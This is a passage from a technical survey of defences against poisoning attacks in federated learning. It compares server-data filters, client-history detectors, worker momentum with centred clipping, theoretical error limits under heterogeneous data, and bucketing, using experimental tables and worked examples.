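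Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and only four server examples per round. In their experiments, Zeno learned as fast as the plain mean without an attack, and it converged better than the mean, the median and Krum when faulty clients outnumbered honest ones. Xie and colleagues also extended the proof to clients with different data, but in that version the server holds the entire training set, and an error of order b/n remains however long training lasts.

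In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) have the server compute the new model with and without each client's update and test both versions on a validation set. Error-rate-based rejection removes the updates that raise the error rate most, and loss-function-based rejection removes those that raise the loss most. The server then combines the remaining updates with a robust rule such as Krum or the median. Fang and colleagues concluded that new defences were still needed against their attacks.

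Leaving out one update at a time works badly against colluding clients. In the ten-client example with three reversed updates, Krum outputs a reversed update whichever single client the server leaves out. Every update then appears to have no effect, so the rejection rule cannot identify the harmful ones. The error rate is also a coarse measure, because with 100 validation examples it can only change in steps of one percentage point.

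### Judging noisy updates one at a time

Scoring updates individually is also vulnerable to noise. Suppose the loss in the 10,000-coordinate example has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The table gives the change in loss after one step, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Update applied | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One honest update | −0.0036 | +0.051 |
| Reversed mean | +0.0095 | +0.043 |
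| Average of seven honest updates | −0.0078 | −0.017 |

At the lower rate, a loss test ranks the honest update first. At the higher rate, a single honest update increases the loss more than the reversed mean does, because its noise makes it overshoot. This noise cancels only when the server averages several honest updates, so scoring each update separately misses the cancellation. Zeno's penalty on length makes the ranking worse, since the reversed mean is the shorter vector.

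Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, try to get around this by testing averages, without an estimate of f. The server measures the loss of each client's model on the server's own data, starts with the best model, and keeps averaging in the next best as long as the loss of the average falls. In the ten-client example with a learning rate of 0.1, it adds the seven honest updates and stops at the first reversed one, which would raise the loss. With a rate of 0.4, it starts with a reversed update and stops there, because adding an identical copy does not lower the loss. The model then takes a full step backwards.

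The experiments had ten clients and lasted 50 rounds, with attacks starting in the tenth round and continuing to the end. In each run, the malicious clients either all flipped labels or all added Gaussian noise to their updates, and they did not coordinate. The table shows average accuracy during the attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The Dirichlet parameter was 1 for mild skew and 0.1 for strong skew.

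| Attack, malicious clients | FedGreed, mild skew | Multi-Krum, mild skew | FedGreed, strong skew | Multi-Krum, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| Flipped labels, 5 of 10 | 86.6% | 54.0% | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Flipped labels, 8 of 10 | 82.7% | 1.0% | 52.3% | 11.5% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 of 10 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 11.7% | 71.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 8 of 10 | 83.7% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 10.0% |

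With mild skew, FedGreed did well even when 80% of the clients were malicious, a share at which Multi-Krum has no guarantee. With strong skew, FedGreed failed against noise attacks. Its accuracy was 19.4% with only three malicious clients, against 79.8% for Multi-Krum. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with very skewed data reduces the server's loss only slightly, so its model can look much like a noisy one. The server may then start from a malicious model.

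The server's data were unusually good in these tests. FedGreed used 5,000 images, half of the official test set, from the same source as the training data, while the other rules had no server data. A server with 5,000 labelled images could probably train a usable clothing classifier from them alone, but the comparison does not include such a classifier.

### One example per class

*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the server's data to one example per class, or ten images for a ten-class task. Accuracy on so few images is a very poor guide to a model's quality, so the server measures how well the model separates the classes. It feeds the images to each client's model and takes the embeddings, which are the vectors that the last layer classifies. It scales them to length one and puts their pairwise cosine similarities in a table called the Gram matrix. The norm of this matrix,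 the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 3.2 if the ten embeddings are all at right angles and 10 if they all coincide. The server drops the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

Wu and colleagues used 500 clients, of which 50 took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of clients malicious, FedGraM reached 72.6% accuracy against small shifts and 73.1% against Min-Max, compared with 62.4% and 48.5% for error-based rejection. Accuracy barely changed as the malicious share rose from 5% to 15%, the largest share they reported in this comparison. Because the cut is fixed at 30%, some malicious models must survive whenever they exceed 30% of a round.

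A malicious client can also train its model to spread all embeddings apart without learning the classes. This attack cut FedGraM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.0% with similar client data and 40.5% with skewed data. Replacing the final average with a trimmed mean raised it to 72.3% and 65.8%, because the attack had moved the malicious models far from the honest ones. A malicious client could also send honest embedding layers with a corrupted last layer. The filter would not detect this, because the Gram matrix does not depend on the last layer.

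### Poor server data and a malicious majority

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, test server learning with data that differ from the clients'. For CIFAR-10, the server had 900 photographs from STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, it had 900 synthetic images made from a cursive font. A model trained on either server set alone reached only about 22% accuracy.

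The server uses one of two filters. The angle filter drops updates whose cosine with the server's gradient is negative. The loss filter scores each update by its inner product with the server's gradient minus 0.1 times the update's squared length, and drops the lower-scoring half. With either filter, the server then takes the geometric median of the remaining models and limits the length of the result. Finally, it trains the new model for a few steps on its own data, a step Mai and colleagues call server learning.

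They sampled 20 of 1,000 clients per round for CIFAR-10. Half of the malicious clients reversed and rescaled their updates, and the other half trained on shifted labels. The table gives accuracy with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3.

| Filter | Server learning | No attack | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.8% | 66.1% | 9.0% |
| Angle | No | 69.3% | 43.2% | 13.1% |
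| Loss | No | 71.7% | 56.6% | 9.9% |
| None | Yes | 73.5% | 65.5% | 9.9% |
| Angle | Yes | 72.0% | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| Loss | Yes | 71.5% | 69.9% | 52.9% |

Only the loss filter with server learning still worked when 60% of the clients were malicious. On EMNIST, this combination reached 74% to 80% accuracy with 60% malicious clients and a suitable weight on the server's training, compared with about 85% without an attack. Neither the filter nor server learning was enough alone. Without server learning, both filters reduced accuracy when 30% of the clients were malicious. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the geometric median, which can already cope with a minority of bad updates, so the main effect of filtering is to lose honest ones. The filters must also have kept some malicious updates. An average round had six malicious clients, and a perfect loss filter would have removed all of them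 along with four honest ones.

Even a perfect filter would sometimes fail when 60% of clients are malicious. The number of malicious clients among the 20 in a round roughly follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12, and the server drops ten updates. In about one round in eight, at least 15 of the 20 are malicious, so even if the server drops only malicious updates, at least half of the remaining ten are malicious. The length limit and the server's own training then have to contain the damage.

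### Known honest clients

A server without data may still know that certain clients are honest. EnCAgg, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs at least two of them:

1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It sorts the distances between pairs of known honest clients and takes one about a fifth of the way up the list as a radius.
3. It groups the projected updates with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points within the radius of one another and marks isolated points as noise.
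4. It takes the cluster that contains the known clients, or the one nearest to them, and keeps the members that lie within three radii of a known client. This stops a chain of malicious updates, each close to the next, from leading into the cluster.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the cluster, and the server groups everything again. The artificial points connect outlying honest updates to the cluster. The server then discards them and averages the real updates in the cluster.

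In the tests, each malicious client chose at random whether to attack in each round. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of the 20 clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 80.7% accuracy against small shifts and 80.4% against Min-Max, close to the 82.0% of the plain mean without an attack. Krum and the plain mean reached about 17% or less. On a news recommendation task, EnCAgg's AUC (a measure of ranking quality where 50% is chance) fell only from 65.3% to 62.3% as the malicious share rose from 5% to 80%.

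Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rule, keeps its updates close to honest ones in the two projected directions, and deviates in all the others. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, against 76.1% for FLTrust. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, eight are honest, and the method allows the server to know up to four of them. The seven competing rules do not include averaging only these known honest clients, so EnCAgg's gain over that simple average is unclear. It probably depends on how much the other honest clients' data add.

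### A trusted opening phase

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) relies on 5 to 15 initial "safe rounds" that the server assumes are free of attackers. In these rounds, the server compares the last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, splits them into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It then fits a normal distribution to the similarities in that cluster. In later rounds, it drops any update whose similarity score is too many standard deviations above or below the mean.

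The tests of GShield used 50 clients, 5% to 25% of them malicious, and non-IID data. The attackers relabelled one class as another, and the main measure was recall on the attacked class, the share of its examples the model still recognised. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, recall was 76.8% with GShield and below 0.3% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was smaller, at 92.3% for GShield and between 80.5% and 88.8% for the others. With 15 safe rounds the gap almost vanished, with GShield at 94.0% and FLAME at 93.7%.

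No malicious client took part in the safe rounds of any test, so the results do not show what happens if one does. Such a client could help set the baseline used to judge it. The baseline may also go out of date. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the cosine similarity between two honest updates falls from about 0.08 to 0.01 when the honest mean shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. Similarities between pairs vary by only about 0.01, so a baseline from the opening rounds could lead the server to reject most honest updates later. Refitting the baseline during training could reduce this risk, but the server would then have to trust the later rounds too.

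### Biased or missing reference data

Screening updates against the server's data relies on those data being representative, rather than on most clients being honest. If the data are biased, the filter may remove honest clients whose updates don't share the bias. For example, a linear classifier's gradient for one image x is (p − t)xᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and t is the one-hot label. Early in training, when the model gives ten classes equal probability, the inner product of two such gradients is 0.9⟨x, x′⟩ if the labels match and −0.1⟨x, x′⟩ if they differ. Pixel brightness is never negative, so neither is ⟨x, x′⟩. If the server had images of only one class, its gradient would therefore have a negative or zero cosine with the gradient of every honest client that lacks this class, and a filter that requires a positive cosine would drop all of these clients.

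A balanced server set avoids this problem. The inner product of its gradient with that of a single-class client is 0.09 times the amount by which the client's images are, on average, more similar to the server's images of the same class than to its other images. This is positive if images of the same class are more alike, as they usually are. The server can then keep all the single-class clients, even though their updates conflict with one another.

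In *FLTG*, Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bias on FLTrust and on their own variant, FLTG. Like FLTrust, FLTG keeps only updates with a positive cosine to g_0, but it weights them differently. The server finds the kept update least aligned with the previous round's aggregate, then gives each kept update a weight of 1 minus its cosine with that one. The least aligned update and any copies of it therefore get a weight of zero. The server's data still determine which updates are kept but, unlike in FLTrust, not how much each one counts.

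The table shows accuracy on MNIST with 100 clients and 100 server images. The clients' data were balanced. The bias is the share of the server's images that come from a single digit, so 0.1 means no bias. The adaptive attack comes from the FLTrust tests.

| Bias | FLTrust, no attack | FLTG, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | FLTG, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
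| 0.4 | 96.1% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 96.5% | 9.8% | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 95.1% | 96.2% | 9.8% | 93.7% |
| 1.0 | 35.5% | 92.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A model that answers "0" to every image has an accuracy of 9.8%. FLTrust tolerated moderate bias but failed under the adaptive attack once 60% of the server's images showed one digit. Its accuracy without an attack was still above 95%, so a test without an attack would not have revealed the problem. FLTG withstood much more bias, but it also failed under every attack when the server's images all showed a single digit. In backdoor attacks at a bias of 0.6, the attack success rate was 90% with FLTrust and 3% with FLTG, while both models remained more than 95% accurate on ordinary images. These thresholds may not carry over to other tasks, because the bias of real server data is rarely this simple and the clients here all had similar data.

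Missing classes also weakened FedGraM. When Wu and colleagues removed half or more of the classes from the server's set, the filter still worked against some attacks but failed against Min-Sum on all three datasets. The angle filter that Mai and colleagues tested had a different problem on EMNIST. When the server weighted its own training heavily, the model settled at a point that suited the server's cursive letters, and the filter dropped the clients' updates. Accuracy was as low as 61.1% without any attacker, compared with 85.5% for the same training without a filter. The loss filter did not stall, because it always keeps half of the updates.

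Mai and colleagues argue that server data can help as long as they differ less from the clients' overall data than the clients' datasets differ from one another. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, since screening with 900 outside photographs that lacked the frog class withstood a malicious majority. The condition also suggests that imperfect server data are most useful when client data are very uneven, which is when comparisons between clients work worst.

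Some servers have no suitable data. A company could often label enough by hand, since the smallest sets that worked in these tests had four examples per round for Zeno, ten images for FedGraM on CIFAR-10 and under 100 examples for FLTrust. This is harder when the examples are private, such as medical records. Wu and colleagues suggest that one of the data owners could act as the server, or that all clients could contribute to a shared public set, though the second option would let malicious clients supply part of the reference data. Mai and colleagues mention data from test clients or beta users, who are easier to vet but may not be typical of everyone else.

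## Using a client's past updates to decide whether to remove it

A server without trusted data can still record what each client sent in earlier rounds. When the server adds up a client's updates over T rounds, independent noise grows like √T while a constant bias grows like T, so the bias eventually dominates, however small it is.

In the 10,000-coordinate example, an honest update lies about 1.0 from the honest mean, and 12 malicious clients out of 50 can shift their updates by 0.34 and still pass a single-round test. The table shows the sums if the shift always points the same way.

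| Rounds | Noise in an honest sum | Accumulated shift | Distance between two honest sums | Distance between a malicious and an honest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 34 | 14.1 | 35.4 |

The shift exceeds the noise after about nine rounds (1/0.34²). From then on, the malicious clients are farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. An attacker can avoid this by changing the direction of the shift, but the shifts then also partly cancel in the model.

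### Removing clients whose sums drift

Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues turned this idea into a filter, SafeguardSGD, in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's update to two running sums, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window.
2. In each window, it finds a reference client whose sum lies within a threshold R of the sums of more than half of the clients.
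3. It removes every client whose sum lies more than 2R from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current updates of the remaining clients.

The factor of two keeps honest clients from being removed. R is large enough that any two honest sums almost certainly lie within R of each other. More than half of the clients are within R of the reference, so at least one of them is honest, and every other honest client is then within 2R of the reference.

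A malicious client can stay in training only if its accumulated deviation remains small. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that such clients do little harm. The number of rounds needed is proportional to α² + 1/n, where α is the malicious share and n is the number of clients. With four malicious clients among ten, this sum is 0.26, compared with 0.1 without them, so training takes about 2.6 times as long, ignoring constants and logarithms.

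The threshold in the proof is too loose for practical use. For a single window, it is 8√(T log(16nT/p)), where p is the allowed chance of error. With ten clients, p = 1% and noise of length 1, a client that shifts its updates by 0.34 would cross 2R only after roughly 45,000 rounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set the thresholds in their experiments with an automated procedure, which requires a trial run of the task on an honest client. They used windows of one and six passes over the training data.

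The experiments trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious (three in the tests of Krum). Training on the honest clients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. In the tailored attack, malicious clients send the reversed gradient multiplied by 0.6 or 0.7, factors chosen to stay near SafeguardSGD's thresholds.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift (0.3 standard deviations) | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
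| Reversed updates | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Flipped labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Tailored, factor 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 28.7% | 74.5% |
| Tailored, factor 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 24.5% | 33.4% |

SafeguardSGD removed every malicious client under the small-shift and reversed-update attacks. It removed none of the clients with flipped labels, but their updates did no measurable harm. It also failed to detect the tailored attack at 0.6, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, where accuracy was 60%, compared with about 68% under the small shift. At 0.7, the server removed between zero and four of the attackers, depending on chance, and accuracy recovered.

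Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested clients that behave honestly for half a pass over the data and then begin the small-shift attack. A malicious client's distance from the reference first grew like an honest client's, then grew linearly, and the server soon removed it. In another version, the server readmits all removed clients at the end of each long window, so a client that recovers from a temporary fault can contribute again. Accuracy under the small-shift attack stayed high in this version.

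### Shrinking the noise instead of removing clients

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider permanent removal very risky and periodic readmission too sensitive to the length of the window. But they agree that the server needs some memory. They study rules whose result doesn't change when the clients' identities are shuffled every round, such as Krum, Bulyan and the median. For any such rule, they construct a simple convex problem on which the expected error never falls below a multiple of δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious, σ² is the variance of the noise and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

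Past updates help only if the same clients are malicious throughout training. If a different set can turn malicious in every round, the limit applies to every algorithm. An attacker who can keep joining under new names has the same advantage, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that participants register in advance.

Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients:

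m_{i,t} = (1 − β) g_{i,t} + β m_{i,t−1}

With β = 0.9, the momentum average covers roughly the last ten gradients. It shrinks independent noise by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which takes the noise in the example from 1.0 to about 0.23, while a steady shift or a steady honest mean keeps its full length. The attackers must reduce their shift from 0.34 to about 0.08 to stay hidden in the smaller scatter. The coordinate-wise median, which made no progress against the original shift, now keeps about 74% of the honest step because the honest mean still has length 0.3. The calculation assumes that the honest mean changes little over those rounds. When it changes quickly, momentum lags behind because it includes gradients from older models.

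Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's aggregate, and computes

v + (1/n) Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)

No client can move the result by more than τ/n. Ordinary norm clipping is the special case v = 0. In the five-client example from the first section, clipping with a starting guess of v = (2, 2) and τ = 2 leaves the four honest updates unchanged and shortens the malicious difference from 52.8 to 2. The aggregate is about (2.16, 2.08). Its inner product with the honest mean is 10.6, compared with 6.5 for clipping to length 5 around zero and 12.5 for removing the malicious client, but the improvement over clipping around zero depends on a good starting guess.

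The guarantee for centred clipping holds when the malicious share δ is at most 10%. After enough repetitions, the expected squared error is at most 4000δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At δ = 10%, the bound allows a root-mean-square error of 20ρ, so the theorem mainly shows that the error vanishes as δ approaches zero.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, usually five of them malicious, the small-shift attack clearly lowered the accuracy of every robust rule without momentum, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules and brought centred clipping very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Another test had no attackers but very unequal class sizes, with each digit half as common as the one before. Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only the two most common digits, while centred clipping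 was unaffected.

### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a detector that asks whether a client's updates change as expected from one round to the next. When the model moves from w_{t−1} to w_t, a gradient changes by approximately the curvature of the loss times the step. The server can therefore predict client i's update as

ĝ_{i,t} = g_{i,t−1} + H_t (w_t − w_{t−1})

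where H_t is an estimate of the curvature from recent changes in the global model and the aggregate. The detector then works as follows:

1. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual update.
2. It combines these distances over the last ten rounds into a suspicion score.
3. It uses the gap statistic, a test for the number of clusters, to decide whether the scores form more than one group.
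4. If they do, it splits the clients in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treats the group with the higher average score as malicious.
5. It removes that group and restarts training.

Restarting training discards the damage done before detection, but also the progress made by honest clients. *FLDetector* reports accurate detection under several model-poisoning attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. After the detected clients were removed, existing robust aggregation rules learned accurate models. Detection started in round 50, and the supporting theorem covers only IID data.

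The prediction carries over whatever was in the client's last update, including noise and bias. In the 10,000-coordinate example, an honest client's update differs from its prediction by about 1.41, because the two contain independent noise. The 12 small-shift clients send an average of 38 honest updates plus the same shift every round. The shift cancels because it is in both the update and the prediction, so the two differ by only about 0.23. If the server found two groups, it would remove the honest one. This problem is smaller when clients compute gradients on large batches, because honest updates then vary less between rounds.

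Khan and colleagues re-evaluated the detector in 2025 with both FedSGD and FedAvg, adding slight noise to the images or labels to make the tasks harder. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every malicious client and removed no honest ones. On FEMNIST, with 60 of 300 clients malicious, it missed every malicious client in all settings. Khan and colleagues explain that data differ more between writers, so the honest updates are more spread out and malicious ones can blend in.

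They also tested an attack that they designed for the detector. The table shows the results with 20% of the clients malicious.

| Dataset | Honest removed, FedSGD | Malicious missed, FedSGD | Honest removed, FedAvg | Malicious missed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

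With FedSGD on MNIST, the server removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20% to about 31%. On Fashion-MNIST, also with FedSGD, it removed 14 of the 20 malicious clients but also about 50 of the 80 honest ones, so the malicious share fell only to about 16%. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found the detector inaccurate in many cases and attributed this to non-IID data.

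FLANDERS, the filter Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues propose in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecasts all clients' models together. It puts the models from one round side by side in a matrix Θ and predicts the next round's matrix as AΘB, where A captures relations between parameters and B captures relations between clients. The server keeps the k clients whose models are closest to the forecast and passes them to any aggregation rule. In a 50-round test on MNIST, an honest client's successive models were more predictable than a malicious client's under four attacks, including one that makes only small shifts to the model.

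FLANDERS excludes a client for one round only. Before updating the forecast, the server replaces the suspicious model with the client's previous one or with the global model, so a client that starts behaving honestly can return. Gabrielli and colleagues assume that the attacker picks new clients to corrupt in every round. No algorithm can guarantee convergence to the optimum in that setting, so the evidence for their filter is experimental.

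### Long and short windows

A long history reveals a small bias but slows the response to a client that changes. Suppose a client behaves honestly for 1,000 rounds and then starts shifting its updates by 0.34. If the server has summed all the rounds, the old noise has a length of about 32, and the shift needs about 98 more rounds to exceed it. In a window that starts when the shift does, it needs only nine. But a short window can miss a smaller shift. For example, a shift of 0.1 needs 100 rounds to exceed the noise, so a 50-round window would not reveal it. SafeguardSGD uses two windows to cover both cases, and in the tailored attack at 0.7 the two-window version caught malicious clients more easily than the one-window version.

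Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, use both long and short gradient histories to distinguish malicious clients from unreliable ones. They report successful detection with up to 47.5% of clients malicious and 10% unreliable.

*Enhancing poisoning attack mitigation in federated learning* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes LSH-FL, in which each client adds random noise to its short-term update history before uploading it. The noise protects the client's privacy and is meant to make it harder for attackers to hide in recent updates. The server combines long-term histories and removes clients whose trend is abnormal. Frontiers Journals' *New Defense Strategy for Federated Learning, Capping Accuracy Loss at 0.47%* (2025) reports an accuracy loss under attack of less than 1% on the main benchmarks.

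The two parts of LSH-FL also work against each other. If the added noise doubled the honest scatter in the example from 1.0 to 2.0, a shift of 0.34 would take about 35 rounds to exceed it, nearly four times as many as before. Malicious clients can also skip adding the noise.

### Clients with little or no history

All of these methods need the same clients to return. If a server samples 50 of 1,000 clients per round, each client takes part about once every 20 rounds, so collecting nine updates from one client takes about 180 rounds. With millions of phones, most clients never build up a useful history, which is why Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector incompatible with cross-device training. Worker momentum has a related problem, because a phone that returns after a long absence would mix its new gradient with very old ones.

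If a client did not take part in the previous round, FLANDERS scores it by the distance between its model and the current global model, which is the length of its update. When the server samples 50 of 1,000 clients, on average only 2.5 of them took part in the previous round. FLANDERS would therefore score nearly every client by length, and an attacker could pass by sending an update of ordinary length in a harmful direction.

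Malicious clients can also build a good record on purpose by sending genuine updates in some rounds, as Zhang and colleagues assume attackers do in their threat model for EnCAgg. In the example, a client that attacks in half of the rounds has an average shift of 0.17 and takes about 35 rounds to stand out instead of nine. Its average harm per round falls only by half, so it can do about twice as much total damage before it is detected.

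### Storing the histories

Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to save every client's update in every round of one MNIST training run with FedSGD. They measured this for FedRecover, which uses the full record to rebuild a model after an attack, and warned that storage is also a problem for any defence that uses past updates. Most of the methods above need much less space. The table gives storage estimates for 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and a model with one million parameters, at four bytes per number.

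| Method | What the server stores | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every update from every round | 400 GB |
| SafeguardSGD | Two sums per client | 0.8 GB |
| FLDetector | Each client's last update and ten rounds of model and aggregate changes | about 0.5 GB |
| Worker momentum with centred clipping | The previous aggregate | 4 MB |

With worker momentum, each client keeps its own 4 MB history. The storage needed for the sums in SafeguardSGD grows with the number of clients but not the number of rounds, and would be 8 TB for a million phones.

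### Honest clients with a constant bias

Adding up a client's updates over many rounds exposes any lasting difference from the other clients, including that of an honest client with unusual data. Suppose such a client's average update is 0.34 away from everyone else's. After 100 rounds, the sum of its updates is about 37 away from a typical honest client's sum, while two typical honest sums are about 14 apart. A threshold that catches the small-shift attackers also removes this client, and a longer history makes the mistake more certain. The proofs for both SafeguardSGD and worker momentum exclude this case by assuming that every honest update equals the true gradient on average.

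FLDetector is less likely to remove a client for a constant bias, because it predicts each update from the client's last one, which already contains that bias. A malicious client that adds a constant shift can go undetected for the same reason.

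## What removal costs when clients hold different data

An honest client with unusual data can look exactly like an attacker. Suppose ten clients each send a single number, and seven send 0 while three send 1. The server is told that three of the ten are malicious (f = 3). If the malicious clients are the three that sent 1, the honest mean is 0. If they are three of the clients that sent 0, the honest updates are four 0s and three 1s, with a mean of 3/7, or about 0.43. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

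| Server's rule | Output | Error if the 1s are malicious | Error if three 0s are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the three 1s | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Drop three of the 0s | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Plain mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Midpoint of the two honest means | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Every possible output is wrong by at least 3/14 (about 0.21) in one of the two cases. A better filter cannot avoid this, because the ten numbers do not contain the missing information.

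### The smallest error a rule can guarantee

*Fixing by Mixing* generalizes this example to a lower limit on κ, the robustness coefficient given earlier for Krum and Multi-Krum. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. This must hold for every set S of n − f updates, because any such set could be the honest one.

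If S contains the seven 0s, they all equal their mean, so the aggregate must be exactly 0. If S contains four 0s and the three 1s, an aggregate of 0 has a squared error of (3/7)² = 9/49. The average squared distance from the mean within S is 12/49, so κ must be at least 9/12 = 0.75. With n − f zeros and f ones, the same steps give κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). This minimum is 2 when 40% of clients are malicious. When half are malicious, S could contain only 0s or only 1s, so the aggregate would have to equal both 0 and 1, which is impossible under any rule.

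### The resulting limit on training

The same ambiguity limits how good the trained model can be. Suppose a client with the number x has the loss (w − x)²/2, where w is the model. The best model for the honest clients is the mean of their numbers, which is either 0 or 0.43. Whatever model training produces is at least 0.21 from the best one in one of the two cases. In that case, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at least 0.046, which is 3/16 of the variance of the honest numbers in the mixed case.

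Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version in their paper on bucketing. They assume that, at every model w, the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance of at most ζ² from their mean. If a share δ of clients is malicious, then for any training algorithm there are client losses for which the honest clients' average loss still has a squared gradient norm of at least a constant times δζ² at the final model. This limit holds even for smooth and strongly convex losses, which are easy to optimise, and it holds however many gradients the clients compute.

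*Fixing by Mixing* gives a matching upper limit. With an (f, κ)-robust rule and a learning rate of 1/L, the best model found in T rounds satisfies

‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(F(w_0) − F*)/T

Here F is the honest clients' average loss, F* is its minimum, G² is the same bound as ζ², and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound requires honest clients to compute gradients on all their data. The second term vanishes with longer training, but the first does not. With three malicious clients in ten, even a rule with the smallest possible κ guarantees only a gradient length of at most 1.7G. With five in a hundred, this limit is about 0.47G.

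A fixed G is often unrealistic. In least-squares regression, for example, the gradients of clients with different data move further apart as the model moves away from their optima. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier theory that replaces G² with G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖². Under that assumption, the largest share of malicious clients that any algorithm can tolerate falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), which is 1/3 when B² = 1 and 1/10 when B² = 8.

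Toso and colleagues also work out what determines the two constants in linear regression when all clients' inputs have the same scale. B² and the part of G² that comes from label noise both fall in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. The rest of G² comes from real differences between the clients' best models, and more data does not reduce it.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can still reach the optimum if G = 0 and B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the fraction of malicious clients and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. G = 0 means that one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, which large neural networks often come close to doing. Even with c = 1 and 10% of clients malicious, B² would have to be below 1/6. Two equally large groups of clients whose gradients conflict have a B² above 1, so the theorem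 covers only mild differences between clients.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Many rules do much worse than these limits require, because they favour the same honest clients in every round. Dropping a random honest update each round makes the aggregate noisier but still correct on average, whereas if the server always drops the same client, the model never learns from that client's data. Two remedies mix the updates before the server applies a rule such as Krum or the median, so that each input represents more clients.

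Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, shuffles the updates, averages them in random groups of s and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. This divides the squared distances between honest inputs by s. But one malicious update corrupts its whole group, so the malicious share of inputs can rise by a factor of up to s.

In the earlier copying example, ten honest clients send +1, ten send −1, and five malicious clients copy a +1. The median is +1, although the honest mean is 0. If the server first averages the updates in random pairs, each pair of a +1 and a −1 averages to 0. Pairs of two +1s rarely make up more than half of the total, so the median of the averages is 0 in about 98% of rounds.

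The table shows what pairing achieved in the two earlier non-IID tests on MNIST, one without an attacker and one with the copying attack.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with pairs | Copying | Copying, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
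| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Pairing recovered most of the accuracy that the two medians lost when there was no attacker, but no rule beat the plain mean in these tests. Copying is a mild attack on the mean, but a single arbitrary vector would have ruined it.

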